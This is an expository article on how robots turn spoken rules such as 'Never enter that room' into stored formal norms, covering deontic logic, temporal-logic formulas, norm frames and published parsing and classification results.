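# Translating natural-language norm instructions into formal robot representations

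## What it takes to turn a spoken rule into a stored norm

When a person states a rule in ordinary words, software has to translate it into a formal expression that the robot can store, possibly for weeks, and test its plans against. A norm here is a standing rule that requires, forbids or permits a kind of action in a kind of situation. Research on this problem takes much of its vocabulary from the philosophy of norms and much of its notation from the logic that computer scientists use to verify programs.

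Take a person who stands in a hallway, points at a door and tells a household robot, "Never enter that room." Four words leave a good deal open. Before the robot can act on them, its software has to settle:

- whether this is a standing rule at all, or an order about the next few minutes;
- its deontic force, that is, whether it makes the action obligatory, forbidden or permitted;
- which action it concerns (crossing the threshold, being inside, reaching an arm through the doorway?);
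- which room "that room" is;
- how long the rule holds;
- whom it binds: this robot, every robot in the house, perhaps the visitors too;
- what would excuse a breach, such as a fire or someone inside calling for help.

A human listener in the same hallway fills in most of this without noticing. Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), drew up a similar list in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). He divides a prescription into six components: character (ought, may or must not), content, condition of application, authority, subject and occasion. Most of these match the robot's list under other names. The authority, meaning whoever gave the rule, is an addition, and it starts to matter when a second person tells the robot that it may go in.

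### Rules, commands and goals

"Never enter that room" and "Close that door" are both imperatives, so the verb's mood doesn't distinguish a rule from a one-off command. Von Wright borrows a test from the jurist John Austin. A master who tells a servant to rise at a certain hour on a certain morning has issued a particular command. If he tells the servant to rise at that hour always, or till further orders, he has laid down a rule. William Blackstone had instead distinguished laws by their audience, since a law addresses a whole class of people. For rules, von Wright agrees with Austin that the instruction must cover an unlimited number of occasions. This test suits robotics because most instructions address exactly one robot. A robot can discard a command once it has carried it out, so if the software stores "Never enter that room" as a command, the prohibition may be gone after the first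 trip down the hallway.

A goal is something else again. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) describes a robot whose goal is to obtain a pack of batteries from a store. Taking the batteries and walking out would achieve it. The norms of the store rule that out, since a buyer must pay before leaving with the goods. A goal fixes where a plan should end up, and it lapses once the robot gets there. A norm restricts every route to every goal, including errands that nobody has thought of yet. *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, builds this division into its problem statement: "drive to the cafeteria" is the task, and stopping at red lights is a norm that the robot must satisfy along the way. (EvoPlan extracts its norms from logs of earlier robot operation, not from spoken instructions, but the division is the same.)

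Some systems deliberately blur the line between goals and norms. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) uses one notation for both. Its example robot has a rule to leave a shop holding everything its user wants and a rule against leaving with anything it has not bought, but it can afford only one item. The first rule is effectively a goal. The robot does not steal because the second rule outranks the first.

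### The processing chain

A robot needs six steps to get from hearing the sentence to staying out of the room: speech recognition, parsing, conversion to logical form, grounding, storage and checking. Real systems merge or reorder some of these steps, but they still have to do the work of each one.

Speech recognition turns audio into words. If the transcript loses the word "never", a prohibition becomes an order to do the prohibited thing. Scheutz, in *Robust Natural Language Dialogues for Instruction Tasks*, lists problems with recognisers among the main difficulties for robots that take spoken instructions, along with disfluent speech ("never, um, that one, don't go in there") and references that only perception or knowledge of the task can resolve.

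A parser then works out how the words fit together. "Never" modifies "enter", "that room" is the thing not to enter, and the unspoken subject is "you". The parser produces a logical form, an expression built from predicates and variables. In the running example, it means that there is a room x that the speaker has in mind, and the listener is never to enter x. For "Do not eat on the bus", the parser in Olson and Forbus's (2022) *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* produces an eating event, someone who performs it, a bus on which it takes place, and a negation around the whole. This still only describes the sentence, so a further set of rules extracts the force, the behaviour and the place from it and builds the norm. Kasenberg and colleagues also need two stages, first parsing the instruction into predicates and then converting those into their planner's notation. They built their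 language component on DIARC, a robot architecture that Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, describe as able to learn new norms, among other things, from a single instruction.

At this point x is still a variable. Grounding links it to the entry `room12` on the robot's map, and with that entry to a test the robot can run, such as whether its estimated position lies inside the outline of room 12. *T3 Planner* (2025), a motion-planning framework, defines its predicate in(A) this way, as the robot being within region A. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, separate the abstract norm from its meaning in a concrete domain so that the same norms can be used in a different building or for a different type of agent. But the abstract norm excludes no actual movement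 until someone supplies the link.

Writing a norm to memory is trivial, but a robot needs a separate mechanism to use it. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), Pepper, a humanoid service robot, asks its human partner in each new place which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible, and saves the answers with a measure of uncertainty. The robot does not yet consult those answers before acting, which the paper leaves for future work.

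The last step is to check the robot's actions against the stored norms. The simplest version looks up one action at a time. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, describe a robot that consults its database of permissions before it performs an action on an object. EvoPlan checks in finer detail, converting each planned action into waypoints and testing them against the norm formulas. When a step fails, it keeps the earlier verified steps, updates its picture of the world and plans again from there. In the running example, a plan to "fetch the mop" might look harmless as a list of actions even though its shortest path cuts through room 12, which only a check on the path would catch. Kasenberg and colleagues' planner instead looks for behaviour that satisfies the stored norms as far as possible, so the robot can still act when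 it cannot keep all of them.

Any checker also needs a policy for actions that no stored norm covers. Tan and colleagues treat any action the robot has no instruction against as allowed. Von Wright would call this weak permission, which requires only that no norm forbids the act. Strong permission requires that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. A store that holds only prohibitions does not record this difference, so it represents a room the owner has cleared for the robot the same way as a room the owner forgot about.

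Even an exact final check can approve a plan that the speaker would not want, because it tests the plan against the stored expression and not against what the speaker meant. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid plan can miss the user's intention when, for instance, it rests on wrong assumptions about the environment. If grounding picked room 11 by mistake, a plan that keeps the robot out of room 11 will pass the check even if it sends the robot into the room the speaker meant.

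### Four temporal operators

Many of these systems represent norms in linear temporal logic (LTL) or a close relative. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer programs. EvoPlan and T3 Planner use signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and clock times. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states, which normally has no end. Each state lists the basic facts that are true at one moment, for example that the robot is in the kitchen. The symbol ¬ means "not".

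The formulas mainly use four operators. In the table, each sequence lists the robot's location at successive moments, and "ok" means that someone gives permission to enter.

| Formula | In plain words | A sequence that satisfies it | A sequence that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬in(room12) | Always: at every moment the robot is outside room 12 | corridor, kitchen, corridor, and so on, without room 12 ever appearing | corridor, room 12, corridor |
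| F in(dock) | Eventually: at some moment the robot is at its charging dock | corridor, kitchen, dock | corridor, kitchen, corridor, kitchen, forever |
| ¬in(room12) U ok | Until: the robot stays out of room 12 until permission comes, and permission does come | corridor, kitchen, kitchen with ok, room 12 | corridor, room 12, corridor with ok; also corridor forever, with ok never true |
| ¬in(room12) W ok | Weak until: the robot stays out of room 12 until permission comes, if it ever does | corridor forever, with ok never true; also the sequence that satisfies U | corridor, room 12, corridor with ok |

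Weak until can be expressed with the other operators, since φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) or G φ, as York University's *Linear Temporal Logic* lecture slides also define it. The choice between U and W still matters a great deal for rules. Someone who tells a robot "Don't go in until I say so" has not promised to say so. Written with U, the rule counts as broken if the person never gives permission, even if the robot stays in the corridor. Written with W, the rule counts as kept in that case, which is the reading most speakers would want.

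G and F also differ in when a violation can be detected. A robot violates G ¬in(room12) at a definite moment, so software watching it can detect the violation or, better, block the step that would cause it. No finite stretch of behaviour violates F in(dock), because the robot might still go to the dock later. A prohibition such as the running example is therefore fairly well suited to automatic checking, while an obligation without a deadline is not.

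### One rule in three notations

The grounded rule can go into memory in several forms, and three of them recur in work on robot norms.

A Prolog-style clause forbids an action if a condition holds. Prolog is a programming language based on logic, in which the sign `:-` means "if" and capital letters stand for variables. Tan and colleagues write the rule against throwing away other people's things as `forbid(trash,O) :- ownedBy(O,A), isAgent(A)`, or in their own shorthand `forbid trash if ownedBy any`. Their vocabulary also has a predicate for areas, `inArea`. With an invented action name, the running example becomes:

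```
forbid(moveTo, P) :- inArea(P, room12)
```

The clause forbids moving to any place P if P lies in room 12. It records the action and the condition, and it generalises easily, since a different condition would cover every room in which somebody is asleep. It cannot record when a norm applies, so it could not express a ban that ends on Friday, and Tan and colleagues' norms apply only to the robot's own actions. Their system would also accept `forbid(moveTo, room12)`, which they class as an object-specific permission (a statement about one action on one particular object) rather than a general norm. "Never enter that room" fits neither class neatly, because it is general about time and specific about place.

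The LTL version is shorter:

```
G ¬in(room12)
```

A temporal logic formula records duration and order, so "until", "after" and "always" all have exact counterparts. It cannot record who gave the rule or why, and plain LTL can express "any room where someone is asleep" only by listing the rooms one by one. Kasenberg and colleagues add variables to address this, but the part of their logic available through spoken instructions allows only a single G ("always") or F ("eventually") per rule, so it can express "never enter that room" but not "stay out until I say so". The formula also lacks deontic force, since it could equally be a prediction that the robot will stay out, and it becomes a prohibition only because the planner treats it as something to satisfy.

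A subtler mismatch is that the person said "enter", but G ¬in(room12) forbids being inside. If the robot is dusting room 12 when it hears the rule, it is already violating the formula. A closer rendering of the ban on entering would be G(¬in(room12) → X ¬in(room12)), where → means "if … then" and X means "at the next moment". This requires that whenever the robot is outside, it is still outside one step later. The two formulas are equivalent for a robot that starts in the corridor. But the longer one lets a robot that starts inside stay there indefinitely, which the speaker may not have wanted either.

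A norm frame is a record with labelled slots for behaviour, context, evaluation and prevalence. Following Olson and Forbus's layout, again with invented names for the concepts, the example looks like this:

```
(isa norm1 Norm)
(behavior norm1 EnteringEvent)
(context norm1 Room12)
(evaluation norm1 Impermissible)
```

The prevalence slot, which records how often people do the behavior, stays empty because the instruction doesn't include that information. A frame records deontic force explicitly and separates what people ought to do (an injunctive norm) from what they commonly do (a descriptive norm). Olson and Forbus also attach evidence to each frame, including the speaker and the sentence that introduced it, so the source of the rule's authority is stored with the rule. The frame cannot record when the rule begins or ends. Its context slot takes types of location, such as buses or libraries,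 so the room behind a particular door needs its own type.

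## Recognising a norm and its force in a sentence

Before software can fill in a norm frame, it has to recognise that a sentence states a norm. A household robot might hear any of these:

- "Don't throw this wallet away."
- "Don't touch dirty things."
- "People never eat on the bus."
- "You should not eat on the bus."
- "You can't go in there."

The wallet sentence protects one object, perhaps only during this afternoon's tidying, while the one about dirty things covers a class of objects and has no end date. "People never eat on the bus" is worded as a report, though a parent might say it to a child as a rebuke. "You should not eat on the bus" can only be read as a rule. "You can't go in there" could mean that the speaker forbids it or that the doorway is too narrow for the robot.

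Grammar offers some clues. Two of the sentences here are negative imperatives, two contain a modal verb ("should", "can") and one is a plain statement with a frequency word. Olson and Forbus built their system around such clues.

### Why "ought" and "is" get separate slots

Their frame keeps evaluation and prevalence apart because psychologists distinguish injunctive norms (what people ought to do) from descriptive ones (what they commonly do). Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren argued in 1990 that the two motivate people in different ways, and found that people litter more in a place already littered. An observer could ride buses for a month to find out whether people never eat on them, but no count of passengers could refute "You should not eat on the bus", because it expresses what somebody wants to happen. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kuang and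 Bicchieri in which telling people what they should do changed compliance more than a descriptive version of the same content.

Cheating is the standard example of why evaluation and prevalence need separate slots, since it is common but almost nobody thinks it permissible. In *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, the slides for their paper, Olson and Forbus imagine a friend who says that we shouldn't cheat and then admits that we sometimes do. The system stores both remarks in one frame, with the evaluation Impermissible and the prevalence Sometimes, and treats neither as evidence against the other.

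Under a rival definition from Sarathy, who draws on Malle and colleagues, an instruction to do or avoid an action in a context is a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. A rule against cheating therefore stops being a norm if enough people cheat. Olson and Forbus reject this as an "optimal world assumption".

The rival definition fits a household robot badly, though it is reasonable for a community, where one speaker can't establish a norm just by stating it. When someone says "Never enter that room", nobody has complied with the rule yet, and the community may consist of one person and a machine. Kasenberg and colleagues also describe moral and social norms as rules that people both obey and expect others to obey, yet their robot adds a rule as soon as its user states one, without checking whether anybody follows it.

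### The values a frame can hold

The evaluation slot uses a five-value scheme from deontic logic. The three basic values are Obligatory, Optional and Impermissible. The other two are sets of these. Permissible means "Obligatory or Optional", and Omissible means "Optional or Impermissible", which covers anything one may leave undone. The sets are useful when the evidence is mixed. After hearing both "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen", the system answers that eating there is Permissible.

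Prevalence ranges from Continuously through Often, Sometimes and Rarely to Never, with two broader values, MoreThanSometimes and LessThanSometimes. A frame must have a behaviour, along with an evaluation, a prevalence or both. The context can be left open.

Olson and Forbus count a frame as an injunctive norm only if its value is Obligatory or Impermissible, and as a descriptive norm only if its prevalence is Often or Continuously. They treat every other frame as a potential norm. Oddly, this excludes "People never eat on the bus" from the descriptive norms because its prevalence is Never, even though it reports a very strong regularity. "You may eat on the bus" isn't an injunctive norm under their definition either, although permissions matter for robots.

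In instructions, "may" and "can" receive the value Optional rather than Permissible. The reasoning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who thought that eating on the bus was a duty would have said "must", so "may" implies that it isn't one. In questions, the same words receive the broader value Permissible, because a passenger who asks "Can I eat here?" only wants to know whether eating is forbidden.

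### From a parse to a frame

The parser, CNLU, maps English words to concepts in a large knowledge base called NextKB. When a word has several meanings, it keeps them all in a choice set for later steps to pick from. In "You can run in the park", "run" might mean a person running or water flowing. A sentence that gives permission should name something an agent can do, so later rules discard the meaning about water.

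The rules that apply such expectations compute what Olson and Forbus call narrative functions: things a speaker does with a sentence, such as introducing a character or, here, introducing a norm. They work by abduction, which means reasoning from what one observes to an assumption that would explain it. The system assumes that the speaker has just introduced an injunctive norm and tries to prove it from the parse. To succeed it must find

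1. an evaluation, usually from a modal verb or a negation;
2. a behaviour, from a link between an action and whoever performs it;
3. a context, from a link between the action and a place.

If the system finds no location, it uses the most general one in NextKB. If it finds no evaluation or behaviour, the proof fails and it builds no injunctive frame. A parallel set of rules looks for a frequency instead of an evaluation and builds descriptive frames.

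The Olson and Forbus slides work through "You should not eat in the bathroom". In simplified notation, the parser produces this:

```
not (ought (d1))

d1:
  you1 performs eat1
  eat1 is an EatingEvent
  eat1 happens at bath1
  bath1 is a Bathroom
```

The top line places the bundle of facts labelled `d1` under "ought" and the "ought" under "not". The evaluation rule matches the top line and returns Impermissible. The behaviour rule looks for an action that somebody performs, finds `eat1` and identifies it as an EatingEvent. The context rule looks for the place where `eat1` happens and finds a Bathroom. The system then writes the frame:

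```
(isa norm1 Norm)
(evaluation norm1 Impermissible)
(behavior norm1 EatingEvent)
(context norm1 Bathroom)
```

Read literally, the top line of the parse, "It is not the case that you ought to eat here", is too weak because it leaves eating optional. English speakers who say "should not" nearly always mean "ought not to", so the evaluation rule uses that stronger meaning. The same correction would be wrong for "You don't have to eat here", where the negation removes the duty to eat, so a rule writer can't treat all negated modals alike.

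Once the frame exists, the system checks whether it already holds another for the same behaviour and context. If so, it adds the new sentence to the earlier frame as evidence, so one frame can hold testimony from several people.

Applying the published rules by hand to the five opening sentences gives mixed results:

| Sentence | Frame that the rules would build | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't throw this wallet away" | throwing away, anywhere: Impermissible | the wallet is gone |
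| "Don't touch dirty things" | touching, anywhere: Impermissible | "dirty" is gone |
| "People never eat on the bus" | eating, bus: prevalence Never | none, if the speaker meant a report |
| "You should not eat on the bus" | eating, bus: Impermissible | none |
| "You can't go in there" | going in, anywhere: Impermissible | no reading as inability; "there" is gone |

The rules can detect a prohibition, but the frame has no slot for the object of the action, so a robot with the frame from the wallet sentence could never take out the rubbish. Tan and colleagues' notation does better. It would represent the wallet sentence as an object-specific permission and, given a predicate for dirt, the other sentence as a general norm.

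In his dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) revised the frame so that its behaviour slot can hold several linked facts. The frame for a ban on cooking peppers with a plastic spatula can now include the peppers, the spatula and the plastic. The prevalence slot now appears only in a footnote. The extraction rules he tested with the new frame still identified only the type of action and who performs it, so they did not extract the objects involved, even though the frame could represent them.

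### How well the extraction works

Olson and Forbus tested the original system on 235 sentences. A hundred of them introduced norms, half injunctive and half descriptive. They wrote some of these themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and web pages. The other 135 sentences introduced no norm and came from simplified Wikipedia articles (on subjects including Immanuel Kant and mathematics) and from one-line stories designed to resemble the norms, such as "Karli yelled in the library" to match "You should not yell in the library".

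The system built a frame for all 100 norm sentences, a recall of 1.00. It also built frames for four of the 135 other sentences, so its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.96. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98. Olson and Forbus then asked the system 94 questions about what it had learned, such as how often someone sings at a recital, and it answered all of them as expected.

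These scores show that the whole pipeline works on the sentences it was built for, but they give little evidence of how it would handle norms as people phrase them at home. Olson and Forbus made sure that every modal and frequency pattern in their rules appeared in the data, and they describe no test on sentences that the rule writers had not seen.

The test also doesn't measure whether a system can tell a standing norm from a one-off order, the distinction that matters most for a robot. The rules treat a bare imperative as an obligation, so "Sit in church" yields a duty to sit in church, and "Close that door" would likewise yield a duty to close things. Most of what people say to robots is one-off orders, but the negative examples come from encyclopedia articles and little stories and don't test for them. A system could score 0.98 and still store every one-off order as a standing rule. To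 avoid this, it would need something like Austin's test from the previous section, which checks whether the instruction covers an unlimited number of occasions.

In 2025, Olson ran a smaller test of the revised system, which had about fifty rules. The only norms among the 105 test sentences this time were injunctive. The system found 48 of the 50 norms and correctly ignored 53 of the 55 other sentences. Both norms it missed were permissions with "can", such as "You can play songs at concerts". It mistook "Jack was reading on the airplane" and "Jack was sleeping in the elevator" for norms. Olson thinks this is probably because "was" makes the parser produce the kind of nested structure that his rules associate with modals. He checked the 48 frames by hand and judged them all correct.

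That accuracy depends on some hand-tuning. "Eat" can mean EatingEvent or HavingAMeal in NextKB, and both are actions, so the narrative functions can't choose between them. Olson gave HavingAMeal a score of 20 and EatingEvent a score of 1, and the system picks the meaning with the higher score. When he switched the scoring off, the system found all 50 norms but got some of their meanings wrong. Another limit is that the rules replace the person in the sentence with a variable, so "Karli should not eat in the library" becomes a rule for everybody.

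### Fixed forms, and what they miss

Kasenberg and colleagues use a simpler method, in which the robot recognises a short list of set phrases, each of which adds or removes a stored norm. A positive norm requires something and a negative norm forbids it. The table shows their list alongside the mapping in the 2021 paper.

| What the person says | Effect in Kasenberg and colleagues | Value in Olson and Forbus |
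|---|---|---|
| "you must", "you should" | adds a positive norm | Obligatory |
| "you have to" | adds a positive norm | not listed |
| "you mustn't", "you shouldn't", "you can't" | adds a negative norm | Impermissible |
| "you don't have to", "you can not" | removes a positive norm | "cannot" is Impermissible; "don't have to" is not listed |
| "you may", "you can" | removes a negative norm | Optional |
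| bare imperative ("Sit in church") | not listed | Obligatory |
| "do not" | not listed | Impermissible |

Fixed forms are predictable and quick to learn, but they are brittle, as the row with "can not" shows. Kasenberg and colleagues treat "you can't leave" as forbidding leaving, and "you can not leave" as permission not to leave, which cancels a duty to leave. Olson lists "can not", spelled with the space, as a prohibition. A listener would use stress and rhythm to tell the two meanings apart, but a transcript normally leaves these out.

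"Never enter that room" is on neither list. It matches none of Kasenberg and colleagues' phrases because it doesn't begin with "you". In the Olson and Forbus mapping, it looks like a bare imperative, which means Obligatory, plus a word from the prevalence scale. If the parser treated "never" only as a frequency and not as a negation, the robot could store a duty to enter the room. One extra rule would fix this, but someone has to anticipate the need for it, and also anticipate "That room is off limits", "I'd rather you stayed out of there" and "No robots past this door". None of these contains a modal verb of obligation or permission.

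Modal verbs also have non-normative uses. "You must turn the key to open the door" describes what opening the door requires, without imposing a duty to open it. Olson and Forbus acknowledge this difference with an example from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, that poison may be a necessary means to a killing, but it does not follow that anyone ought to give poison. Their rules still map "must" to Obligatory. Hart and colleagues face the same difficulty when they count modals in large bodies of text. They treat their counts as a measure of word use, not of obligations, because one form can have several functions.

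### Language models as classifiers of force

Recent tests suggest that smaller and older language models often rely on the same keywords as phrase lists, even though they do not need to be given a list.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into everyday sentences that carry no real obligation. GPT-4o classed 2% of the original sentences as deontic, meaning that they express a duty, and 98% of the altered ones. The open models they tested also classed more sentences as deontic after the change, though Llama 3.1 8B only reached 54%. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of sentences that describe real duties without a modal verb, such as a father updating his children's emergency contacts at school. People asked to rate obligation from 0 to 5 gave such sentences an average of 3.11.

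Part of this comes from how the question is worded. A linguist might well call any sentence with "should" in it "deontic". When Park and colleagues instead asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o's answer was yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the modal. But the keyword also affected human raters less than it affected the model. They gave the altered everyday sentences an average rating of 3.33, compared with 4.90 from GPT-4o. Adding four worked examples and an instruction to reason first cut the average share of everyday sentences that the models labelled as obligations from 88% to 28%, while the share for real duties stayed at 95%.

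For a robot it matters more which kind of norm a sentence states. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, had Mistral 7B, a small open model, sort 443 rules from a university's policy documents into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, without any training on the task. It got 86.9% right overall. The errors weren't evenly spread:

| True type | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
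| Obligation | 290 of 308 |
| Permission | 49 of 75 |
| Prohibition | 46 of 60 |

Most of the misclassified permissions, 22 of them, were classified as obligations. A household robot making this error would treat "You may vacuum the study" as a duty to vacuum it. Kaewsawee and colleagues blame the ambiguity of "may", which also caused problems in their human labelling. In a later audit, they moved twelve sentences labelled as permissions to other classes.

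The model did much worse on clauses from leases, where its F1 for permissions dropped to 0.038. Leases grant permissions with phrases like "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. On the university rules, a simple statistical classifier that used word counts and six modal cues had outperformed the model, with 90.3% correct after training on labelled examples of those rules. On leases, the classifier did about as badly as the model, even after training on lease examples. The model needs no labelled data, but it doesn't yet recognise force any better than the classifier does.

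The surrounding text can make up for much of this. On its own, "The dog must be in the garden" could be a rule about the dog or a guess about where it is. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether models' internal representations separate these two senses of "must" and "may". On isolated sentences, the largest model they used, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, identified 98% of the rule-like uses of "must" but only 19% of the guesses. When a preceding sentence made the meaning clear, it identified 93% of each.

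Without context, such a model defaults to the sense that is more common in written text, which may not be the more common one in speech at home. Başar and colleagues cite corpus studies in which 84% of uses of "must" in mostly written American English express requirements and the like. In recordings of British mothers playing with two-year-olds, 65% of uses express guesses. Speech to toddlers is an imperfect proxy for speech to robots, but it is probably a closer one than newspaper text.

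All of these tests used models well behind the best of 2026, so the error rates probably overstate what a current system would get wrong. Başar and colleagues also tested only "may" and "must", not sentences like "You can't go in there", which can express either a prohibition or an inability. To tell which is meant, a robot needs facts from outside the sentence, such as the width of the doorway and whether the speaker has any say over the room. If those facts don't settle the meaning, a robot that mistakes an inability for a prohibition loses the use of a room until someone corrects it, while one that makes the opposite mistake will go in as soon as it finds that it fits through the door.

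## Translating the sentence into a formula

Once software has recognised "Never enter that room" as a prohibition, it has to turn the sentence into a formula it can check the robot's plans against, such as G ¬in(room12). This step is called semantic parsing. Researchers first wrote grammars for it by hand, then trained parsers on examples, and more recently have used language models. These methods fail in different ways, and their published scores are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing.

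### Building the formula word by word

Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) stores two things with every word: a category, which fixes what the word can combine with, and a piece of meaning. A word of category VP/NP becomes a verb phrase (VP) once it finds a noun phrase (NP) on its right. Its meaning is a function, so λx. enter(x) takes an x and returns enter(x). A small lexicon for the running example, somewhat simplified, looks like this:

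```
never   VP/VP   λp. G ¬p
enter   VP/NP   λx. enter(x)
that    NP/N    picks out the one the speaker means
room    N       room
```

The parser combines neighbouring words wherever their categories fit:

1. "That" takes "room" and gives a noun phrase, which grounding links to `room12`.
2. "Enter" takes that noun phrase and gives enter(room12).
3. "Never" takes the whole verb phrase and gives G ¬enter(room12).

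Each grammatical step in parsing the sentence has a matching step in building its meaning, so if the formula comes out wrong, a developer can trace the error to the entry for one word. However, the parse fails if a word has no entry.

Kasenberg and colleagues parse instructions with a CCG. The resulting formulas all have the same structure. Any quantifiers come first (∀ for "every", ∃ for "there is"), then at most one G or F, then a conjunction of simple predicates. The conjunction and any of its predicates may be negated. Each predicate takes at most one argument.

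Their shopping robot has the rule "You must not leave the store while holding anything which you have not bought." With invented predicate names, the derivation goes like this:

1. "Leave the store" becomes leaveStore, which needs no argument because there is only one store.
2. "Holding anything" becomes holding(x), and "which you have not bought" becomes ¬bought(x).
3. "While" puts all of this at the same moment: leaveStore ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x).
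4. "Must not" rules out that combination at every moment, so G ¬ goes in front.
5. "Anything" supplies the quantifier. The rule is that there is never an unbought x that the robot carries out, or G ¬∃x(…). But quantifiers have to come first, and moving ∃ out past a negation turns it into ∀.

The result is:

```
∀x. G ¬(leaveStore ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))
```

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. If the software moved the quantifier without changing it, the formula would begin with ∃x and require only that there be at least one item the robot never steals. A robot could satisfy that by stealing the watch and leaving the glasses.

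The fixed shape, with the quantifier in front, also changes the meaning of the robot's other rule, to leave the store while holding everything. The obvious formula is F(leaveStore ∧ ∀x holding(x)), which requires a single exit with all the goods. The fixed shape turns this into ∀x. F(leaveStore ∧ holding(x)), which would also allow a separate trip for each item. That difference is harmless for a shopper, but the limit of one argument per predicate matters more in a household. No predicate can relate two variables, so "Don't give any child another child's toy" has no translation in this fragment.

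The formula for "You must leave the store" contains the operator F ("eventually"), although no word in the sentence expresses it. Negating that formula gives the prohibition on leaving, since ¬F p is equivalent to G ¬p ("always not p"). Using F works here only because leaving is an event, which happens at a particular moment. "You must stay in the corridor" describes a state, and with an F the robot could comply by standing there once. A translator therefore has to distinguish verbs that name events from verbs that name states.

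Kasenberg and colleagues demonstrate their system with sample dialogues but don't measure its accuracy, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of later systems.

### Entering and being inside

"Enter" names an event, but the robot's position estimate supplies a state, in(room12). One can define the event through the state: the robot enters room r if it is outside now and inside at the next moment. Putting that definition into the grammar's output and simplifying gives:

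```
    G ¬enter(r)
  = G ¬(¬in(r) ∧ X in(r))
  = G (in(r) ∨ ¬X in(r))
  = G (¬in(r) → X ¬in(r))
```

(The last line relies on the sequence having no end. There is always a next moment, so "not inside next" means the same as "outside next".)

This is the longer of the two formulas that the first section compared. A translator that treats "enter" as another word for "be in" produces the shorter one, G ¬in(r). They disagree only about a robot that starts inside, such as the one caught dusting:

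| What the robot does | G ¬in(r) | G(¬in(r) → X ¬in(r)) |
|---|---|---|
| starts outside, stays outside | kept | kept |
| starts outside, goes in | broken | broken |
| starts inside, leaves, never returns | broken | kept |
| starts inside, leaves, goes back in | broken | broken |
| starts inside, never leaves | broken | kept |

Most speakers would presumably be happy with the third robot and annoyed by the fifth, but neither formula matches both reactions. Adding ∧ F ¬in(r) to the longer formula makes it match both, but F sets no deadline, so the robot could keep dusting for a week before leaving.

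The shorter formula is worse in practice because it can leave the robot stuck in the forbidden room. No plan can undo a breach that has already happened, so if the planner doesn't act on formulas it can't satisfy, the robot will stop where it is.

### Learning from what a robot did

Writing a grammar and labelling thousands of sentences with formulas both require an expert. Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid both in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*. They trained a parser on sentences paired with recordings of what a simulated robot did, without giving it any formulas.

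The robot moved around a seven-by-seven grid containing fruit and landmarks (a flag, a house, a tree). Each sentence came with three recorded executions in different random layouts. A program generated 1,000 sentences from a fixed grammar. Six paid annotators, who knew nothing about robotics, wrote another 1,000 by watching the executions and describing them in their own words.

Training worked as follows:

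1. A neural network reads the sentence and proposes candidate formulas. The software lets it write only well-formed LTL.
2. If a candidate rules out any of the three executions, its reward is zero.
3. Otherwise a planner, which already knows how to carry out formulas, estimates how probable each recorded action would be for a robot following the candidate. The average of these probabilities is the reward.
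4. In some versions, a second network also has to reconstruct the original sentence from the same internal representation, which discourages the parser from dropping details.

Step 3 penalises formulas that are too loose. Suppose the robot fetched a pear, took it to the tree and stayed there. The formula "eventually be at the tree" permits these actions, but a robot with only that goal would be unlikely to fetch the pear first. The planner therefore gives the actions a low probability, and the formula gets a low score.

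The generated sentences have reference formulas, so Wang and colleagues could use them to compare this parser with one that had learned directly from the formulas. The right-hand column is for the version trained by reinforcement learning with the second network.

| Measure | Trained on formulas | Trained on executions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula permits all recorded executions | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Planner behaves correctly when given the formula | 36.7% | 41.3% |
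| Overlap of symbols with the reference formula (F1) | 94.9% | 23.9% |
| Formula is logically equivalent to the reference | 91.3% | 8.7% |

The same parser scores 83% or 9%, depending on the measure. The measure in the first row overstates the parser's accuracy, since a formula that permits everything would score 100%. The one in the second row understates it, because the planner also makes mistakes and succeeded only 37% of the time even when nearly all the formulas were correct. On the human sentences, which have no reference formulas, the parser scored 79.3% on the first measure and 43.3% on the second.

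One of the parser's errors shows where the gap comes from. For an instruction to eventually be near both the house and the flag and stay there, the reference formula was F G(house ∧ flag). The parser produced G F(house ∨ flag), which means returning again and again to at least one of them. A robot that goes near both and stays there satisfies both formulas, so the recorded executions could not reveal the mistake. More executions helped a little, raising equivalence in one version from 2% with three per sentence to 14% with seven.

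A more basic obstacle for norms is that the target logic has no negation. Wang and colleagues left it out because their annotators were very unlikely to produce sentences that needed it. Somebody watching a robot has little reason to list the places it didn't go. But without negation, the parser can't express any prohibition, such as "Never enter that room."

Wang and colleagues did run into the problem of events and states, from the other side. "Always hold the gem" fails at the first moment unless the robot happens to start with the gem in its hand. They replaced each predicate p with closer(p) U p, so that the robot has to keep approaching the condition until it holds. A similar device would rescue the robot caught dusting:

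```
closer(exit) U G ¬in(room12)
```

A robot inside the room must head for the exit until it is permanently outside. A robot already outside only has to satisfy G ¬in(room12).

### Placeholders instead of names

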